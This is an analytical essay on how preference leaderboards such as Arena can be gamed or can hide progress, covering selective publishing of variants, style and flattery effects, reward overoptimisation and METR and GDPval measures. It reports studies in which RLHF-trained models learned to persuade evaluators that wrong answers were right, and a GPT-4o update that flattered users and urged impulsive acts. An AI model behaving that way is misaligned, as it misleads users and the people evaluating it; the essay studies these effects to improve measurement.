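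When people understand an expert's objection to an answer and still prefer that answer, the expert ratings reflect a different taste. That taste can still be the right thing to measure, since a literary magazine needs to know what its editors will like and a design agency needs to know what its art directors will accept. But a model that improves in these ratings has moved closer to what those professionals like, and the public may not notice any improvement.

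## Can a system win more votes without getting better?

A model can rise on a leaderboard without becoming more useful. Its developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score. The model may also present the same content more attractively, flatter people, or persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

### Publishing the best of many tests

Every score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a company enters 50 identical copies of a model on Arena under different codenames, and each collects 3,000 votes, a third of them ties. The typical random error in each score is about 5 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be above the true value by about 2.25 times that error on average, so if the company publishes only that score, the model will look about 12 points better than it is.

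Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could benefit from this effect. They identified 27 unreleased models that Meta had on Arena in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from universities. Arena published scores only for models that a company went on to release.

Singh and colleagues disagreed with Arena about how much this helps. They reported the gain in their simulations inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain, but only about 27 to produce the second. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team objected that the gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen. Arena ran its own simulation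 of identical models, based on real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 12 points in the example above.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered the same small model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, a 38-point gap that is harder to explain by chance alone.

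If the variants' true scores differ enough, most of the winner's lead comes from those differences rather than luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error is 5 points. The winner will score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 18 of those points will be real. Arena considers this part of the gain legitimate, since a good test should help a company find its best model. The Decoder quoted Arena's team as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But the 18 points are real only in the sense that Arena's voters would award them again. The winning variant may be better at everything, or it may just suit those voters. A competitor that entered only one model also had no chance to select a winner this way.

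An advantage gained by luck, unlike a real one, shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the error to about 7 points, which is still as large as the gap between the top two models in November 2026. Counting only the new votes would remove the error immediately.

In May 2025, LMArena began to label a model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 new votes had come in. By April 2026 the rule covered every model that a company had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Companies may still test several variants, and Arena shares the results of unreleased ones only with the company. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had asked Arena to go further and show,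 beside each leading model, how many variants its maker had tested and all their scores, so that readers could tell whether one variant had stood out or all of them had done well.

### Practising on the voters' questions

Companies that test on Arena also see what the site's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent and that the researchers had left many of them out. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure.

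Past questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. About 7 per cent of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To see how much Arena data could help a company, they trained three copies of a model with different amounts of it and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from the site. An LLM judge compared the copies' answers with those of a Llama model.

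| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that no person had voted on these answers, so the result does not show how many Arena points the training would add. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on it. The experiment still shows that training on a site's own prompts can produce a large gain on similar prompts without a gain on another test.

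Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena, and Arena depends on the cooperation of the large labs.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first assumed this was the model Meta had released, then corrected himself because the public had received a different version.

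Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference, because many models ranked between the two had almost the same score, but voters clearly preferred the experimental version.

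Meta had not broken an explicit rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, it had labelled the entry "experimental" and told reporters that it tries out all kinds of versions. Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants an early score for a forthcoming model to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.

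That rule ensures that the public gets the model that won the votes, but it still allows a company to release a model with long, cheerful, heavily formatted answers.

### Taking style out of the score

Arena tries to deal with this by estimating how much voters reward style and subtracting it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry equation:

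log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z is a difference between the two answers, in length, headings, bold text or lists. For length it is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. The method then rescales each z so that the effects of the four features are comparable. The fit estimates the weights, g, together with the models' scores. If a model wins only because it writes longer answers, the fit attributes those wins to g₁ and not to the model's score.

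Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249, and the other three weights were 0.031 or less. If two models are otherwise equal and one answer is longer by one standard deviation of z, the longer answer should win about 56 per cent of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 Arena points. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

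The correction can lower a model's score for doing something useful. A model might give longer answers because it explains each step of a calculation, and voters might prefer those answers because the steps help them. The equation contains no measure of helpfulness, so it may attribute those wins to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials, which could vary an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content the same.

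Style control can also remove too little of style's effect on votes, because it adjusts only for the features someone has thought to count. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth. Either it had real strengths or voters liked something about its style that the four style terms didn't measure.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested the second possibility in April 2025 by also controlling for the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. An LLM sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, the experimental Maverick fell further. Emojis had almost no effect, but a positive tone had a small one. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time.

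However, tone is difficult to separate from content. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time, but LMArena's examples suggest that voters may have been rewarding correct answers rather than a harsh tone. The very negative example correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The mildly negative example gets a riddle about a girl's sisters wrong, answering seven instead of one.

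New biases can also appear when a site changes. In 2026, Arena began turning some chats with a single model into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a term for each bias, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Voters also differ in the styles they reward. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, the odds of winning fell by 4 per cent for each standard deviation of extra verbosity, with model strength held fixed, whereas Arena's 2024 weight for length implies a rise of 28 per cent. HUMAINE's participants held longer conversations about their own concerns, and most of them voted at least a year later, so either difference might explain the contrast. A correction estimated from Arena's votes might therefore be wrong for another group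 of people.

Style is only part of what wins votes. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that better model intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the average user's gain from improved models, and 71 per cent of the gain for coding.

### Approval without correctness

Persuasion is harder to correct for than formatting, because a persuasive wrong answer may look just like a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using questions and programming tasks with known solutions. Evaluators had only a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

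Training raised approval by 14.3 points in programming and by 9.4 or 6.0 points in question answering, depending on the reward model, but it hardly changed how often the answers were correct. With the reward model designed for question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random whether each answer was right or wrong. In particular, they accepted more wrong answers as right.

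When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more correct and misled people much less often. The problem was therefore that models could earn the original reward by being convincing, not the training method itself. Evaluators with more time, or with tools to check the answers, might have caught more of the errors.

A related problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

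The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's usual prepared evaluations. OpenAI also judged from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

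The update also added thumbs-up ratings as a training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the updated model with more thumbs-up ratings was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the test had the same flaw as the training signal. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, and OpenAI published no figures, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

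OpenAI concluded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A person who asks whether to leave a job can rate the encouragement immediately but will not know for months whether it was good advice. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release that fails them, even when users' ratings are good.

### How much does flattery help?

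HUMAINE estimates how strongly ordinary people reward flattery. Prolific had an LLM judge score each conversation for flattery, verbosity and how well the answers achieved the user's goal. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common (95 per cent range 2.39 to 2.60) as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

Flattery still helped, and among all votes, each standard deviation of extra flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. With the strength of the models held fixed, it multiplied the odds by 1.12, compared with 1.28 for achieving the user's goal. An odds ratio of 1.12 turns an even contest into a win rate of about 53 per cent, equivalent to a lead of 20 Arena points. People also slightly favoured unjustified confidence, as expressing an appropriate degree of doubt multiplied an answer's odds of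 winning by 0.91.

The estimated effect of flattery is 1.33 across all votes and 1.12 when a model's strength is held fixed, which suggests that the more successful models flattered more, at least by the LLM judge's scores. Prolific treats 1.12 as the true effect and attributes the rest to weak models that happen to flatter. But weak models lose more often, so if they were the flatterers, the figure for all votes would be lower than 1.12. Some models may have succeeded partly because they flattered. Holding strength fixed leaves out that benefit, since it compares a model's more flattering answers only with its less flattering ones. The full effect of flattery may therefore be larger than 1.12, but how much larger can't be determined from these votes.

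Prolific also recalculated its ranking to remove the advantage models gain from flattery, length and unjustified confidence. The new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

### Why a ranking can miss flattery that every model shares

That near-perfect correlation is compatible with a large amount of flattery, as long as the models share it. Suppose that a model's score is the sum of its quality, q, and the votes it gains from flattery, f. The leaderboard predicts votes from the difference between two scores:

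s(A) − s(B) = [ q(A) + f(A) ] − [ q(B) + f(B) ]

If one company makes its model more flattering by one standard deviation, the model gains about 20 points. If every company does the same, each f rises by 20, so the differences between models and their ranking stay the same, but every user now gets a more flattering assistant. Style control would not reveal the change either, because it also uses only differences between the two answers.

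Keeping an old model on the site would show that something had changed, but not what, because the new models would all gain 20 points on the old one, just as they would if their answers had improved.

HUMAINE has found no such drift so far. The correlation between how recently a model joined the study and how much it flattered was only 0.01. However, between mid-2025 and 2026, the share of contests won by a less effective answer because of its length or flattery rose from 6.6 per cent towards 9 per cent. Prolific attributes the rise to models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface qualities decide more close contests. If so, companies will have more to gain from flattery as their models converge, even if voters care about it no more than before.

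### When the proxy rises and quality falls

Beyond a certain point, training a model against a proxy can make the model worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large model.

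The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour with a distance, d:

d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

They found that the true score of the chosen answers closely followed the curve

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here α reflects how well the proxy tracks quality at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy stops tracking it. The true score peaks when d equals α/(2β) and then falls. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar, d × (α − β ln d).

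Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With 1,400 answers to choose from, d is √(7.24 − 1.00), or 2.5, and the true score peaks at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The table gives the proxy score in standard deviations, assuming proxy scores are normally distributed.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Proxy score of the chosen answer | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
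| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 4.9 | 1.02 |

The best of a million answers has almost twice the proxy score of the best of a hundred, yet it is worse. A developer who saw only the proxy column would think the model was still improving.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more verdicts, tracked true quality better in the experiments. But the experiments used another model's scores as the measure of true quality, so the curves show only how far a proxy departs from that model. If a proxy is instead trained to predict human approval, and people approve of some flattering or wrong answers, quality could start to fall before approval does.

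Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preference votes, without a separate reward model. Quality sometimes began to fall before the model had gone through its training data once.

Using several proxies can help. Coste and colleagues (2023) repeated the original set-up with a quarter of the training verdicts deliberately wrong. They trained several reward models and rated each answer by giving more weight to the lower scores. This almost eliminated the decline when they chose the best of many answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such groups of reward models reduced the problem without removing it, because the models often made the same mistakes. If the voters all favored flattery, every reward model trained on their votes could learn the same preference, and even the lowest score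 for a flattering answer would be too high.

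## What limits can a preference score reach without showing it?

A model can also get better while its preference score barely moves. On a test with an answer key, a score of 100 per cent shows that the test can't register further improvement, but Arena scores have no maximum that would show this. If raters stop noticing improvements, each new model beats the previous one by a smaller margin, which would also happen if the models were improving more slowly. A hidden ceiling is a level of quality above which a measure stops registering improvement without its scores showing it.

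### A ceiling that anyone can see

The measurements made by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached a visible limit in 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can mark the results.

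In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because few of the tasks were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The results also began to depend more on METR's method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but made less difference to older ones. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results from a new set of longer tasks.

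Arena's margins of error give no such warning. If a model wins a share p of n decisive votes, the typical random error in its lead is about

174 / √( n × p × (1 − p) ) Arena points

For a given number of votes, Arena's estimates are most precise when each model wins half the time, as happens when voters cannot tell the two apart. A thousand votes give an error of about 11 points in that case, and 18 points if one model wins 90 per cent of the time.

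### A perfect system with a 70-point lead

Suppose that raters compare a perfect new system with an existing one, and see a difference between the answers on only 20 per cent of prompts. The perfect system wins all of those. On the other 80 per cent, raters choose at random or call a tie, which Arena counts as half a win. The new system's win rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A system that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with another leads it by 70 Arena points. It would reach 60 per cent by winning on 20 per cent of prompts and splitting the votes evenly on the rest, where raters see no difference between the answers. A much less capable system that won on the same 20 per cent of prompts would get the same 70 points if raters saw no difference on the rest.

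More generally, if raters see a difference on a share v of prompts, the highest possible win rate is (1 + v)/2.

| Prompts on which raters see a difference | Highest win rate | Largest lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 |

Releasing the improvement in stages makes almost no difference. If one model fixes half the faults raters can see and its successor fixes the rest, each gains about 35 points.

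The limit is looser if answers to the same prompts can keep getting visibly better. For example, raters might see differences only between jokes, which make up 20 per cent of prompts, and every new model might be funnier than the last. Each model could then lead its predecessor by 70 points, and scores could keep rising. But even the tenth model would win only 60 per cent of direct votes against the first, because raters would still see no difference on the other 80 per cent of prompts.

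The 20 per cent is an assumption, and the real share is hard to estimate from Arena's votes. The share of ties is not a reliable guide, because people who see no difference may still pick one of the answers.

### Four generations with two explanations

Raters may also gradually stop noticing improvements. Suppose that each of four new models is better than its predecessor by the same amount, worth 150 Arena points if raters noticed all of it, but they notice all of the first improvement, half of the second, a quarter of the third and an eighth of the fourth. The scores would be the same if raters noticed everything but the improvements themselves started at 150 points and halved each time.

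| New model | True gain if raters notice less each time | True gain if progress slows | Lead over the previous model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 70% |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 61% |
| 3 | 150 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 150 | 19 | 19 | 53% |

The votes are identical whether the true gain is 600 points or 281, so the fourth model scores 281 points above the original model in both cases. If the pattern continues, all later models together will add less than 19 points, because the leads add up to at most 300.

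A lead is the true gain multiplied by the share of it that raters notice. Votes measure only the product, so a developer who sees the lead halve cannot tell which factor has halved. Smaller leads also take many more votes to detect reliably. By Lee's rule, the first lead takes about 60 decisive votes and the fourth about 3,600. A developer who collects 500 votes each time will probably find no significant difference by the fourth model, and may conclude that progress has stopped.

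The example assumes that true gains come in equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has such units, although any claim that AI is "hitting the wall" depends on them. This is a serious problem in matters of taste, where it is easy to say that this year's poem is better than last year's, but much less clear what it would mean for next year's to improve by the same amount.

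### Why raters might miss an improvement

Many prompts are too easy to separate strong models. If someone asks how many kilometres there are in ten miles, two strong models will give the same answer, so voters have no reason to prefer the better one. In November 2025 Arena introduced a filter that picks out expert-level prompts, about 5.5 per cent of the total, and reported that these separate models more sharply. If two models differed visibly only on those prompts, and the better one won every vote on them, its overall lead would be 19 points. Harder prompts would raise this limit even if the voters stayed the same.

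People can also overlook a visible fault, as crowd workers did when they judged translations one sentence at a time. Gostev tested models on about 155 nonsensical questions. One was how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to its indentation style, and how much to the length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model objected at first, but then called both features strong indicators of engineering culture. People who ask such a question in earnest have not noticed what is wrong with it, so they may well prefer the answer that accepts its premise. A new model that learned to reject false premises might even lose votes from them.

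At other times people know what to check but have no way to check it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could verify every step. A proof checker can confirm the second result, but a visitor to Arena comparing two black hole derivations can probably judge only how clear and confident they seem. If both look plausible, votes may split evenly even though one derivation is wrong. More time, a search engine or a physicist's help would raise this limit. Extra time helps less with a fault that nobody thinks to look for.

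A score can also stop rising because people want different things. Suppose five readers like answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and each votes for the answer closer to their favourite length. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a 300-word answer beats an answer of any other length. A new model that can write equally well at every length gains nothing from this skill unless it has access to each reader's favourite length. With that information, it would win four of the five votes against the 300-word answer and tie the fifth, for a win rate of 90 per cent if a tie counts as half a win.

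Better raters and harder prompts would not raise this last ceiling, because the raters are already right that the 300-word answer is the best single answer for these five people. A flat score would fairly reflect how well the models serve the group with one answer, but not how well they could serve each reader separately.

### Does relative preference have a ceiling?

Gostev argues that models cannot saturate Arena's votes the way they eventually saturate ordinary benchmarks, because "There will always be one model better than the other."

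A preference score has no upper limit, but its points come from voters. If voters see no difference between a new model's answers and the old one's, the new model won't score higher.

A leaderboard would have a leader even if no model were better than any other. If Arena listed ten identical copies of a model under different names, each with a margin of error of 6 points, the first and tenth would typically be about 9 points apart by luck alone. Their order would change as new votes came in, which might look like competition.

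Arena scores had probably not reached a complete ceiling by early 2026, because voters still rejected both answers in about 9 per cent of battles between leading models. A new model that satisfied voters every time an existing model failed to, and split the other votes evenly with it, would have led that model by at least 31 points. Some of those voters might have rejected any answer, so the real room for improvement may have been smaller.

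### The same score nine months apart

Claude Opus 4.6 joined Arena's text leaderboard in February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two weeks after that release, both models had 1503 points, according to the list published by ifeng.com (凤凰网). All six Anthropic models in the top ten had almost the same score.

| Model | Joined the text leaderboard in 2026 | Score in late November |
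|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 1503 ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 1501 ± 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1504 ± 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1503 ± 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 1506 ± 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 1503 ± 9 |

With these margins of error, the scores of six identical copies of one model would typically spread over six or seven points, so the five-point spread here is no evidence that voters preferred any of the models to the others. The table leaves out weaker models, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 1493 in September.

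Fable 5.2 had only 5,216 votes, compared with 84,188 for Opus 4.6. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap could be about 9 points in either direction, which means voters would choose Fable 5.2 over Opus 4.6 between 48.6 and 51.4 per cent of the time, not counting ties. That margin of error is large enough to hide a modest improvement, but not one of 50 points.

METR's results suggest much faster progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Doubling every four months makes horizons nearly five times as long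 in nine months. This is the trend among the best models, not a direct comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5.2. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an earlier METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### How far can METR's trend be trusted?

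METR's measure has problems too, since a steady doubling time does not prove that models improve by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which makes recent doublings easier to compare.

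The human completion times are uncertain too, since METR estimates them from a few attempts, or from an expert's guess when nobody completed the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

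A more basic objection is that well-defined tasks differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts were extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR, which may account for part of the gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

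In newer tests, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can therefore improve quickly at tasks that a program can mark but slowly at tasks that require judgement. Many of the requests on Arena are closer to tasks that require judgement.

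### What could explain the tie?

Fable 5.2 may give better chat answers than Opus 4.6 without voters noticing. It may have improved mainly at long technical tasks, which few visitors set in a chat window. Its answers might also be better in substance but written in a style that people like less. Finally, its chat answers may be no better than those of Opus 4.6.

Arena's other leaderboards give some support to the idea that the gains lie outside chat. In November, Fable 5.2 came first on the leaderboards for building web pages and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Web voters also distinguished between two of its predecessors that text voters could not tell apart. In the September list in 凤凰网, Fable 5.1 led Fable 5 by 133 points at building web pages, enough to win about 68 per cent of votes between the two. On the text leaderboard, it was 3 points behind in September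 and 1 point behind in November, after many more votes. Fable 5.1 ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Fable 5 may not have, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's lead on web pages.

Arena's visitors can therefore see large differences between recent Claude models when the task exposes them. But they may still miss improvements in chat. A visitor can discover a broken button on a web page by clicking it, whereas a wrong step in a written argument may look just like a right one. The same gain in reliability could therefore earn a model many votes on the web leaderboard and none on the text leaderboard.

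There is less evidence about style. Anthropic reports that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models, which counts slightly against the idea that people dislike how it writes. However, they tested it before its release and were not comparing it with Opus 4.6. A preference for a warmer or more direct tone could also affect the scores despite Arena's correction for style.

A general ceiling on the text leaderboard is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other companies' models continued to rise. The top score rose from 1507 in early September to 1527 in late November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first. The gap between first and tenth place grew from 15 to 26 points. The models named on both lists changed by at most 4 points, so the scale itself had hardly moved. Voters evidently liked something about the new models from Google and Meta, but whether that was better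 content or a more appealing style is as unclear as it is for Fable 5.2. Even so, Carbon's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6, a model from February, means that it would win only about 53 per cent of decisive votes between the two.

Gains outside chat are the best-supported explanation for the tie on this evidence, but we cannot tell from the votes how much the other explanations contribute. If Fable 5.2 gained 20 points for better answers and lost 20 for its style, it would tie with Opus 4.6. It would also tie if voters missed every improvement, or if its answers had not improved. Once Fable 5.2 has as many votes as Opus 4.6, the margin of error on the gap between them should fall from about 9 points to about 4. If the gap is still close to zero, these explanations will all fit the votes as well as they do now.

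## Which checks can reveal a hidden ceiling?

If Arena's voters are missing an improvement in Fable 5.2, evidence of it has to come from something other than what they noticed.

### Planting a fault

A researcher can give raters pairs in which one answer is already known to be better. For example, take a correct answer about a medicine, change the dose in a copy, and mix the two versions in among ordinary pairs. If raters notice the wrong dose in a share h of pairs and guess in the rest, they choose the correct answer with probability

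p = h + (1 − h)/2

so h = 2p − 1. If 65 per cent of votes go to the correct dose, raters noticed the error only 30 per cent of the time.

If h is low, most of the progress on that kind of error will not show up in votes. Suppose an old model makes the error in 20 per cent of its answers and a new one never does. If raters always noticed it, the new model would win 60 per cent of votes and lead by 70 Arena points. If they noticed it 30 per cent of the time, the new model would win 53 per cent and lead by 21 points.

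Experiments with planted faults suggest that h can be low. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had a model write deliberately flawed answers. Raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and paid reviewers caught only about a quarter of them.

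A confident tone can also hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of model-written answers and found that it distorted how many factual errors people perceived. A planted error should therefore be stated as confidently as the answer around it, or raters may find it more easily than a real one.

The nonsensical questions that Gostev collected could supply ready-made pairs of answers, one that rejects the question and one that treats it as sensible. In his tests, GPT and Gemini models accepted the nonsense about half the time, and more reasoning sometimes made them do worse. However, an LLM judge graded the answers, and some that it passed still tried to accommodate part of the question. Someone would have to check each pair before treating one answer as known to be better.

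Raters can judge the same planted pairs every year, much as frozen models help to reveal drift in their standards. If h stays at 80 per cent, they have not become less attentive to those faults. But newer models' faults may be subtler than the planted ones, and researchers can only plant errors that somebody already knows how to recognise. Raters who reliably catch wrong doses may still miss errors in a derivation in black hole physics.

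### Harder prompts

If two models answer most prompts equally well, a site can compare them on the prompts where they are most likely to differ. If the gap is small on ordinary prompts but large on hard ones, that suggests the ordinary prompts were too easy to show the difference.

LMSYS found such a case when it added a category for hard prompts in 2024. It had a language model label each prompt on seven criteria, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and kept the prompts that met most of them. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind on hard prompts.

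An overall score can almost completely hide a difference like this. Suppose a new model wins 60 per cent of votes on expert prompts, which make up 5.5 per cent of Arena's total, and half the votes on all other prompts. It leads by 70 points on expert prompts but by only about 4 overall. By Lee's rule, about 260 decisive votes on expert prompts are enough to detect the expert-prompt gap reliably, while detecting the overall gap takes tens of thousands of votes on all prompts.

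If the gap does not widen, the models may be equally good, or the voters may be unable to judge the hard answers. A wider gap can also be misleading, because a company may have trained its model specifically on expert work. The gap would then reflect that speciality rather than a general improvement that easy prompts concealed.

Arena's hard prompts also change over time. Giving each new model the same saved set of prompts would avoid that problem until developers began to train on it.

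### Comparing AI with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, compares AI models' work with people's work instead of with other models'. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished version. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's, without knowing which was which. If two models score about the same in public votes but one does much better when compared with professionals' work, the public is probably missing a difference in quality.

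At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and about 85 per cent for GPT-5.5 in April. This score has a maximum, so anyone can see when a model is getting close.

But counting ties as successes can raise the score when graders miss faults. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 50 and loses 20, for a score of 80 per cent. If the grader overlooked a serious error by the model in half the ties, more careful grading would lower the score to 55 per cent. Graders who saw no differences would give every model 100 per cent. Two experts agreed about 71 per cent of the time, so the difference between the models' work and people's was often debatable.

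OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with experts about 66 per cent of the time, about five points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites this gap, and OpenAI's statement that the grader is "not a full substitute for industry expert graders", as reasons to keep using human graders.

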